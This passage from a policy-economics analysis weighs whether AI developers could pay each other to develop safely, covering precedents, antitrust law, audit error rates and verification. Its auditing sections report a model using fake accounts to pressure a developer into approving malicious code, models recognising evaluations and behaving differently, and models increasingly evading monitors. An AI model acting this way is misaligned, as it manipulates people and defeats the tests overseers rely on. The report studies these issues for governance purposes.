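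The fund's committee has equal numbers of donors and recipients. It approves plans and releases much of the money in instalments as countries meet their targets. Countries report their own consumption, but air samples provide a separate check. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas used to make insulating foam, had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted.

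Members have now phased out nearly all the chemicals the treaty originally covered. The payments alone don't explain this, because the treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and chemical companies had developed substitutes.

The fund resembles an outside sponsor more than a rival, and it covers only the cost of switching. An AI developer would also want compensation for a smaller chance of winning. In Fernández Domingos and Han's race, covering only the ordinary earnings that a safe company gives up would fall well short of the payment needed to make safety the dominant strategy at a 30 percent risk.

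### The wider record of negotiated payments

Deryugina, Moore and Tol (2021), in *Environmental applications of the Coase Theorem*, collected cases in which people, companies and governments bargained over environmental harm. In some the polluter paid, and in others the victim did. These four involved payments to pollute less:

| Payer | Recipient and condition | Payment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
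| France, Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland | A French state-owned potash mine, to put less salt into the Rhine | The mine's lost profits, with the Netherlands paying 34% and France 30% | Agreed in 1972 and revised in 1991 |
| Vittel, a mineral water company | 26 farmers near its spring, to use as little nitrogen fertilizer as possible | A sum in advance, an annual fee and subsidized labor and advice | Long-term contracts, though some farmers refused to sign |
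| Japan | Seven Asian countries, to adopt cleaner energy technology | More than $500 million | Plants in the program installed equipment to remove sulphur, but others did not |
| Finland, with support from Norway and Sweden | Mines and smelters in northwest Russia, to emit less sulphur | Offers over about a decade | No clean-up |

The Russian attempt failed partly because contracts were hard to write and enforce there. Even the successful bargains could be difficult. At one point in the Rhine talks, the Netherlands recalled its ambassador from France.

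Deryugina and colleagues could not establish whether any of these outcomes was efficient. If both sides sign voluntarily, each presumably expects to gain, but nobody can observe the best deal available. In laboratory experiments, researchers can tell whether an outcome is efficient because they set the payoffs. In two early experiments with full information and one person in control of the decision, pairs reached the efficient outcome 89.5 and 97 percent of the time.

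The real cases are also a poor sample because nobody records such bargains systematically. Many disputes that look easy to settle end up in court, often because the parties disagree about who has the right to do what. AI developers would face the same problem, since it is unclear whether a developer has a right to take risks unless its rivals pay it to stop, or whether the rivals have a right to be free of those risks.

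The number of companies also affects whether they can agree. Research on companies drilling into shared oil fields found that groups of four or five could negotiate an agreement, groups of 10 to 12 could agree only to ask the state to intervene, and larger groups reached no agreement. This pattern fits the theory of free-riding.

Payments can also keep a harmful practice going. In 2008 the World Trade Organization ruled that American cotton subsidies broke trade rules by harming Brazilian exporters. The United States then agreed to pay Brazil $147 million a year and kept the subsidies, as Kennard, Krainin and Ramsay recount in *Coasian Bargaining in World Politics*. In their model of two bargaining states, allowing payments can also make talks more likely to fail if one state doesn't know how well the other would do without a deal. A developer that hides how far ahead it is would put its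 rivals in a similar position.

### Paying a rival to enter later

Pay-for-delay deals in medicines are the closest commercial parallel, because one company pays a competitor in the same market to hold back. Under a 1984 American law, a company can apply to sell a generic copy of a medicine by arguing that the patent is invalid or doesn't cover its product. The patent holder usually sues. In a pay-for-delay settlement, the patent holder pays the generic company to drop its challenge and stay off the market until an agreed date.

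Suppose the patent holder earns 100 a year as the only seller. If a generic company entered, the patent holder would earn 40 and the generic company 20. If the patent holder instead pays the generic company 30 a year to wait, it keeps 70, and both companies are better off. Together they earn 100 instead of 60, and the extra 40 comes from patients and insurers, who keep paying the higher price.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law along with the Department of Justice, estimated in a 2010 study that these deals cost American consumers $3.5 billion a year. Settlements that included a payment kept generics off the market almost 17 months longer, on average, than settlements without one.

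The Supreme Court considered such a deal in *FTC v. Actavis* (2013). Solvay, which sold the testosterone gel AndroGel, had sued generic drug companies over a patent. Under the settlement, Actavis agreed to stay out of the market until August 2015, 65 months before the patent expired. Solvay agreed to pay Actavis an estimated $19 million to $30 million a year for nine years, and promised smaller sums to two other companies. The companies described the money as payment for services such as promoting AndroGel to doctors, but the FTC argued that it was payment for delay.

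A lower court had dismissed the case because the delay did not extend beyond the life of the patent. The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to three, holding that a large, unexplained payment can break competition law because a company confident in its patent would have little reason to pay so much. But it refused to presume that all such payments are illegal, and required courts to weigh each deal's harm against its benefits.

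Pay-for-delay shows that self-interested rivals will offer conduct payments, that these payments can change behavior, and that private contracts can hold the arrangement together. It also shows that a deal's success is little evidence of its merits. Two AI developers might both prefer mutual restraint because it makes a disaster less likely, or because it lets them spend less on computing and charge more for older models. The four payoffs R, T, L and P could be identical in both cases, so the companies' willingness to sign would not show which reason they had.

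The flow of money offers a partial test of whether a scheme resembles pay-for-delay. In pay-for-delay, the patent holder pays while everyone keeps to the agreement. Equal payments promised between AI developers cancel out when all of them are safe, so no developer profits from the payments. A frontrunner that pays a laggard to pause looks much more like Solvay.

### What American law would make of it

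The main American rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements "in restraint of trade." Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason," weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds "per se," or outright, including agreements between competitors to limit output, without considering the companies' reasons.

Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause in AI development could fall into the second group. A formal agreement to pause carries the most legal risk, while a company that pauses on its own faces little, because section 1 requires an agreement. Separate contracts between each company and a shared auditor that could trigger pauses would be easier to defend than a formal agreement, but one company's failed test would still hold back another's product. Felstead also notes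 that the commitments, verification and penalties for defection that make a pause effective are what a plaintiff would use to prove that an agreement existed.

Promised payments would add to that evidence. In *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990), one provider of bar exam courses withdrew from Georgia in return for a fee and a share of its rival's revenue. The price of the rival's course soon rose from $150 to more than $400, and the Supreme Court held the agreement unlawful on its face. The Court weighed the circumstances in *Actavis* because the patent might have given the companies a right to exclude competitors. An AI developer that paid a rival to delay a model would usually have no such right.

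A court might not accept safety as a defense either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act rests on the assumption that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic where the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. Even so, a company's lawyers would have to consider the possibility of years of litigation and triple damages.

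The risk would vary with what the developers paid for:

- **Delaying or limiting a model** would carry the greatest risk, because the payment would directly reward lower output.
- **Testing or safety research** would be easier to defend if each company could still choose its own release dates and prices. Courts would be more likely to apply the rule of reason.
- **Sharing profits** would create a separate problem. In *Citizen Publishing v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court condemned two newspapers for pooling profits, since this weakened their incentive to compete. The next year Congress created an exemption for some newspaper agreements.
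- **Money from a government or other sponsor**, promised to each developer separately, would carry less risk as long as the developers did not also make an agreement among themselves.

Payments for testing are the easiest to defend under competition law, but in Gan's model extra safety work prevents far fewer catastrophes unless developers also share a common limit on speed. An agreement to limit speed is the kind most likely to be illegal.

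If the promises were illegal, they would also not be binding, because American courts generally refuse to enforce a promise if doing so would carry out an unlawful restraint of trade.

On September 18, 2026, subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow development. As Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, the complaint relies largely on public statements made on the day Amodei called for a slowdown. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, but they object to an agreement to do so, which they say makes paid subscriptions less valuable. A signed contract with payments would be much stronger evidence of an agreement than public support for a proposal.

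### What European law would make of it

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements between companies that restrict competition, explicitly including those that limit "technical development", and makes them void. The Court of Justice of the European Union applied this article to pay-for-delay deals in 2021, when it upheld fines on the Danish company Lundbeck and several makers of generic antidepressants. European courts treat such a deal as a restriction "by object", which requires no proof of its effects, if the only plausible explanation for the payment is that the companies would rather not compete.

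Under the same article, an agreement may still be lawful if it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposes no unnecessary restrictions, and leaves real competition in place. Two earlier cases suggest whether an AI agreement might qualify.

In 1999 the European Commission allowed washing machine makers to agree to stop selling their least efficient models. It estimated that the environmental benefit to society was more than seven times the extra cost of the machines. In 2021, however, it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for an agreement with Daimler that held back cleaner cars. The three companies had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the agreement.

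A safety agreement between AI developers could both raise the standard of testing and delay more capable models. The companies would have a better case under competition law if they paid one another for meeting a minimum standard than for staying below a maximum capability. They would also have to show that their customers benefited. That may be easier for an agreement to prevent a catastrophe than for one to prevent many environmental harms, because the customers would be among the catastrophe's victims.

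European officials have not encouraged the idea. In September 2026 the EU's top competition enforcer argued that competition reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. A senior American official was more open, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about proposed safety collaborations before judging them.

### Should safety agreements be exempt?

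The main argument for an exemption is that legal uncertainty discourages useful cooperation. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, have avoided even discussing how to stop Chinese laboratories from copying their models. The agencies added to the uncertainty in late 2024 by withdrawing their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They have since sought comments on a replacement, and several groups, including the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), have asked for clearer rules.

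New guidelines would help, but they could not stop private lawsuits or claims under state law. There is a precedent in cybersecurity, where the agencies announced in 2014 that competition law should not prevent companies from sharing information about attacks, and Congress created an exemption the next year. Just Security's contributors are not neutral, since their institute advised on the bill they recommend.

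That bill is the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which Democrat Adam Schiff and Republican Jim Banks introduced in July. It would protect companies that share information about serious AI risks, such as help with biological weapons or the loss of human control. It would also protect agreements to delay or limit the development or release of AI, if their only purpose is to reduce those risks. The companies would have to notify the Department of Justice beforehand, but would not need its approval. In court they would have to prove that they acted in good faith and for that purpose. The department could still ask a judge to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the risks overall.

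The bill does not mention payments between developers. A company could argue that a payment was part of a protected agreement, but would have to show that no substantial part of its purpose was commercial. That would be easier to show for equal promises that cancel out than for a large payment to one rival. Working out the right amount could also be a problem, because the developers would need to know what each stood to gain by racing, and the bill's protection for sharing information does not cover prices or costs.

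Opponents doubt the companies' motives. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies seeking both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. He was giving a personal opinion, and he worried that regulation would keep out new competitors while an exemption let the existing ones cooperate (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The Trump administration later called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, has ruled out supporting an exemption, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse.

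The companies disagree about how much antitrust relief they need. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that work could begin without one. Evan Miller, a competition lawyer, also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the companies have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests.

Most of the competition experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a panel published in November, opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the competition agencies would help. One warned that industries have often used safety to justify standards that restrict competition. Another objected to asking the agencies to weigh safety against lost competition, because the agencies lack the expertise. Companies can already ask the agencies for an opinion on a specific plan,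 but the answer often takes months.

The case for a narrow exemption is reasonable where companies need to share warnings or agree on a short delay to deal with a specific danger. It is weaker for payments, given what happened with medicines. If Congress did allow payments, it could reduce the risk of disguised collusion by requiring promises that cancel out when everyone complies, a fixed end date and public notice. The Senate bill, however, would keep the companies' notices confidential, so customers might never learn that an agreement existed.

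A law requiring AI developers to slow down would avoid much of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring with one another. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes such a law, including limits on how fast developers may use AI to improve AI. Developers would face government penalties for racing, so they would have less need to pay each other to stop.

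## Enforcing the promise and verifying the condition

Developers that promise to pay each other need evidence of which of them raced, just as a government would if it fined them for racing. The evidence must be in a form that a court or arbitrator will accept. The recipient must prove that it was safe, and the payer must prove that it has the money and will pay even if it wins the race and no longer needs anyone's goodwill. Under mutual promises, each developer must prove all of this because each is both recipient and payer.

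### Audits that make mistakes

Suppose an auditor inspects both developers, and a developer that passes collects a payment δ from its rival. Safe work passes with probability h and unsafe work with probability f. A safe developer then expects to collect hδ and an unsafe one fδ, so the promise rewards safety by only

δ(h − f).

A developer that needs an incentive of g to choose Safe therefore needs a payment above g/(h − f).

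In Fernández Domingos and Han's race, with a 30 percent risk of a setback and one choice for the whole race, the required incentive is 42.2. If 95 percent of safe work passes but 40 percent of unsafe work does too, the payment must exceed 42.2/0.55, or 76.7. The payment grows quickly as f approaches h:

| Unsafe work that passes (f) | h − f, with h = 0.95 | Payment must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 | 44.4 |
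| 20% | 0.75 | 56.3 |
| 40% | 0.55 | 76.7 |
| 60% | 0.35 | 120.6 |
| 80% | 0.15 | 281.3 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 844 |
| 95% | 0 | No payment is enough |

A developer that races alone and avoids a setback earns 121.6, so it could not cover the payment from its winnings if much more than 60 percent of unsafe work passed. If f were higher than h, the payment would reward cutting corners. That could happen if the auditor relied on developers' own reports, because a developer that searches hard for faults in its models will have more to report.

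Audits that wrongly fail safe developers also matter. With perfect audits, equal promises cancel when both developers are safe. If h is 95 percent and errors are independent, each safe developer has nearly a 5 percent chance of failing while its rival passes. It then owes 76.7, more than the 59 it earns from the race, and collects nothing. The expected net payment is zero, but a cautious board might still refuse to sign.

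A second auditor helps if the two make different mistakes. If two independent auditors must both pass the work, h falls to about 90 percent and f to 16 percent, and the required payment drops from 76.7 to 56.8. A third auditor lowers it to 53.2, but a fourth raises it slightly because more safe work fails. Auditors who run the same tests on the same documents will tend to make the same mistakes, and if their mistakes are identical, adding auditors leaves the payment at 76.7.

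Developers can also raise f on purpose. Suppose an unsafe developer can spend 20 on making its work look safe, which raises its chance of passing from 40 to 80 percent. At a payment of 76.7, the higher chance of passing is worth about 31, so the developer spends the money. Safe is then the better choice only if 0.15δ exceeds 42.2 − 20, which requires a payment above 148. Since a larger payment gives developers more reason to deceive the auditor, spending on better audits may achieve more than increasing the promised payment.

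### Payers that cannot or will not pay

An unsafe developer may lose everything before it pays its debts. With a 30 percent risk of a setback, its safe rival collects only 70 percent of the time, which raises the required promise from 42.2 to 60.3.

An unsafe developer that is ruined also doesn't pay its own debts. If it races against a safe rival, it owes the promised payment x, but with a 30% risk of ruin it expects to pay only 0.7x, so the promise needed to deter it rises from 26.1 to 37.3. In general, with a risk of ruin p, both thresholds are divided by 1 − p.

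Unreliable audits raise the required payment. With the audit errors above, it must exceed 42.2/(0.7 × 0.55), or about 110, which is nearly everything a lone unsafe winner has. It must be larger still to account for the debts that ruin cancels.

A winner might also refuse to pay even if it has the money. A company with a decisive lead in AI might matter so much to its government that no court could seize its assets, or it might outlast any lawsuit. Even with perfect audits, if a solvent winner pays only half the time, the promised payment must exceed 120.6. If it pays less often, the required payment soon exceeds the winner's entire earnings.

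A deposit solves both problems. If each developer hands the money to a third party before the race, the safe one is paid no matter what happens to its rival, and the threshold returns to 42.2. But tying up money is expensive. If the race lasts two years and leaving money idle costs a developer 10 percent a year, a deposit of 42.2 costs 8.9, out of the 11.4 that each developer gains from mutual safety. With the unreliable auditor, the deposit has to be 76.7 and costs 16.1, so neither developer would want the deal. Poor audits can therefore make the deposits needed for a credible promise too expensive.

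Escrow deposits like these are routine in business. Buyers of private companies often leave part of the price with a third party for a year or more, to cover claims that the seller misdescribed the business. Rivals also honor very large conditional promises when the condition is plain. AT&T owed T-Mobile's parent company $3 billion in cash, plus wireless spectrum, if its purchase of T-Mobile USA fell through. When AT&T abandoned the purchase in 2011, nobody could dispute that the condition had been met, and AT&T paid.

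American coal mining shows the danger of accepting a promise instead of a deposit. Federal law requires mining companies to guarantee the cost of restoring the land before they dig, but some states let large companies back that guarantee with only their own finances. Three of the biggest went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with more than $2 billion of these unsecured guarantees outstanding. The fall in coal prices that made them likely to abandon mines also left them without the money to restore the land. A setback in the AI race could likewise leave a developer unable to make the payment it had promised.

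Software could hold the deposit. Willis and colleagues suggest smart contracts as one way to commit players to transfers. These are programs that carry out an agreement automatically when preset conditions are met. Developers would not need to trust someone to hold the money, but they would still depend on whoever told the program that a developer had been safe.

### What a contract could name

"Develop safely" is too vague for a contract, so the developers would have to name something that an outsider can check. Willis and colleagues observe that contracts requiring particular actions can be harder to specify or enforce than contracts that only transfer rewards. The following conditions are all possible, but each has a weakness:

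| Condition | Can a rival or court observe it? | How can a developer game it? | How closely is it tied to safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety spending | Yes, through audited accounts | By relabelling other research | Loosely |
| Computing power used in training | Partly, through power use and chip records | By hiding chips or using them more efficiently | Moderately, since it limits speed but not carelessness |
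| A test passed | Yes, if an outsider runs it | By training the model for the test | Closely, but only for the danger tested |
| A release delayed | Yes | By using the model internally | Loosely |
| An auditor's favorable opinion | The opinion, but often not the evidence | By withholding evidence or choosing a lenient auditor | Potentially the most closely |

Safety spending is the easiest condition to put into a contract and probably the least useful. Much research makes models both safer and more capable, so a developer could meet a spending target by moving existing projects into its safety budget. Even a developer that spends the money as intended can still speed up, as the laboratories do in Gan's model.

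A limit on computing power addresses speed directly. Large data centers are hard to hide, and outsiders can roughly check compliance from their electricity use. A developer's records would be more precise, but Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites compute and training information as examples of what the company considers too commercially sensitive to publish. A limit on speed is also the kind of agreement most likely to break competition law.

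AI models can behave differently when they recognize a test, so tests may be less objective than they seem. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests advanced models before their release. In one of its evaluations, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because of better training or greater awareness of being evaluated. A contract that paid for passing such a test would pay the same amount either way.

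Evaluation awareness is common. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases in one test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that this awareness may be more widespread than the company believes.

Anyone can see whether a company has released a model, but a company that delays release can still use the model in its own research. Risks now emerge earlier, during development, according to AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). A reward for delay might even help a developer that wanted to race in secret, since the developer would be paid for keeping its best model hidden from rivals.

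That leaves the auditor's opinion, which can be based on everything else in the table. The best available contract would probably combine a limit on computing power, which is relatively easy to check, with an auditor's judgment about how the developer used that power. How well this worked would depend on the auditor's access, independence and skill.

### Auditing in late 2026

The most detailed public examples come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement mainly on later evidence, including its own tests.

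The same split appeared in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed the August report for METR. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

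Anthropic would have earned a payment both times if the contract required only that the auditor think the risk was low, but neither time if it required the developer to show that the risk was low. The second standard is safer for the public, but it doesn't necessarily make the payment more effective. Suppose an auditor applying it passes only 5 percent of unsafe work but also only 50 percent of safe work. The required payment is then 93.8, compared with 76.7 for the more lenient auditor, because a developer gains less by being careful.

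A contract would also have to specify who decides close cases. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Both sides would have had grounds to sue if millions of dollars had depended on that threshold.

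Confidentiality is a particular problem when the payer is a competitor. Anthropic gave METR employee-like access in October, and METR used extensive private data to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing information that could accelerate other developers. Under a payment contract, one of those developers would be paying based on evidence it could not see. It would need at least an arbitrator who could see the evidence and keep it secret.

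The auditor must be independent of both the payer and the recipient, because each developer gains when it passes and its rival fails. Anthropic's criteria exclude evaluators that hold shares in the company they evaluate. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, close social ties to the industry, and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The complaint about authority would matter less under a payment contract, because METR would need only to deliver a verdict, not the power to stop Anthropic, and the contract could treat any withdrawal of access as a failed audit. Staffing and social ties would remain problems.

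One auditor can examine several rivals. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the danger from AI agents that the companies use internally. A shared auditor would have less reason to favor any one developer and could hold them all to the same standard.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed in September, may instead lead each company to choose its own auditor. The companies have until December 31 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) points out that they face no penalty for missing the date. Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*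 (Stan, 2026). Conditional payments could supply the missing penalty, but if each developer's auditor decided whether rivals owed that developer money, every company would have a strong reason to hire a lenient auditor.

An experiment with factories in India suggests how much the choice of auditor matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied factories that chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the factories polluted less. If the same reform cut f from 40 to 8 percent in the AI race, the required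 payment would fall from 76.7 to 48.5. But the danger of an AI model is much harder to measure than factory pollution, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

Auditors' tools may also be getting weaker. AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) finds that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are declining, some faster than its researchers had expected. Recent models solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning, and they more often get past monitors that see only their actions. AISI says that no other method can yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

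This means f could rise after the developers sign a payment contract. If it rose from 40 to 60 percent, a payment of 80 that had been large enough would be about 40 too small. The developers could agree to adjust the payment as audits improve or deteriorate, but they would need to know the error rates, which nobody has measured for audits of whole companies. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

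Researchers could estimate the error rates by planting faults in models. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could not examine the model's internal workings or training data, failed. One small exercise with four teams is far too little evidence for setting a number in a contract, but repeating it with many faulty models and many sound ones would give estimates of both f and h, and would show how much they depend on what the auditors can examine.

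### Companies under one law, and states

Two American companies could enforce their agreement in American courts if it was lawful. A judge can compel a company to produce documents and its employees to testify under oath, and can order its assets seized. Employees who know their company broke its promise can report it. Companies in different countries can agree to arbitration, and a treaty obliges courts in most countries, including the United States and China, to enforce foreign arbitrators' awards. But courts may refuse if an award conflicts with public policy, and a government that regarded its leading AI company as a military asset would have strong reasons to protect it.

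No court can reliably make a state pay, but states can still use deposits. In January 1981, to end the hostage crisis in Tehran, the United States moved about $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an escrow account at the Bank of England, in the name of Algeria's central bank. Once Algeria certified that the 52 American hostages had left Iran, the bank released the money. The United States and Iran had no diplomatic relations and distrusted each other, but the deal worked because both trusted Algeria and the hostages' departure was easy to verify.

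A later bargain with North Korea had a condition that was harder to check. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium program in return for 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year and two nuclear power reactors. Inspectors confirmed the freeze at the main site, but in 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, another route to a bomb. The oil shipments stopped, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon. An AI agreement that paid a state for closing its known data centers could fail in the same way if the state also had secret ones.

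Research on verifying AI agreements has therefore concentrated on computer chips. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a check with three steps:

1. Chips used in large data centers occasionally save a record of the model they are training.
2. The developer keeps enough information about each training run to prove to inspectors how it produced those records.
3. Governments track the supply of advanced chips, so that nobody can collect enough of them in secret.

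*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) finds that states could eventually verify compliance by combining six largely independent approaches. Some are built into the chips, some use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and the rest rely on people, for example through whistleblower programs. Because the approaches are largely independent, a state would have to deceive all of them at once to cheat undetected. However, some of the technology has not yet been built or fully tested.

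These methods can show how much computing power a state used and perhaps what kind of model it trained, but they are much less suited to showing whether the model is safe. States could therefore enforce a payment for limiting development more easily than one for developing carefully. Companies under one legal system have better ways to check whether a model was developed carefully, but they face more legal risk if they agree to limit development.

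### What money cannot replace

Willis and colleagues assume a common currency that all players value equally. If a unit of money were worth half as much to the developers as a unit of the other stakes in the race, each would have to promise more than 84.4 instead of 42.2. Equal promises would still cancel when both developers were safe, but the deposits would be twice as large.

Most of what a company could gain by racing is money, so this may be a modest problem for companies. But some of their leaders also want to decide how the technology develops, and a payment to stand aside would not give them that influence.

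The problem is more serious for states, whose survival may be at stake. A state that stayed safe and lost the race might face a much stronger opponent, which could take the money back.

Ukraine's experience illustrates the difference. In 1994 it agreed to give up the nuclear weapons left on its territory after the Soviet Union collapsed. In return it received fuel for its nuclear power stations, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. The fuel arrived, but Russia broke its promise when it seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

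A payment in kind might reduce the fear of losing instead of compensating for it. For example, developers could agree in advance that whoever wins will share its most capable model with any rival that stayed safe. Each unit this adds to a safe loser's payoff lowers the payment needed to make Safe dominant by one unit. If it raised that payoff from 5.4 to 25.4, a payment of just over 22.2 would be enough. But developers cannot deposit a model that does not yet exist, so the loser would still depend on the winner to keep its word.
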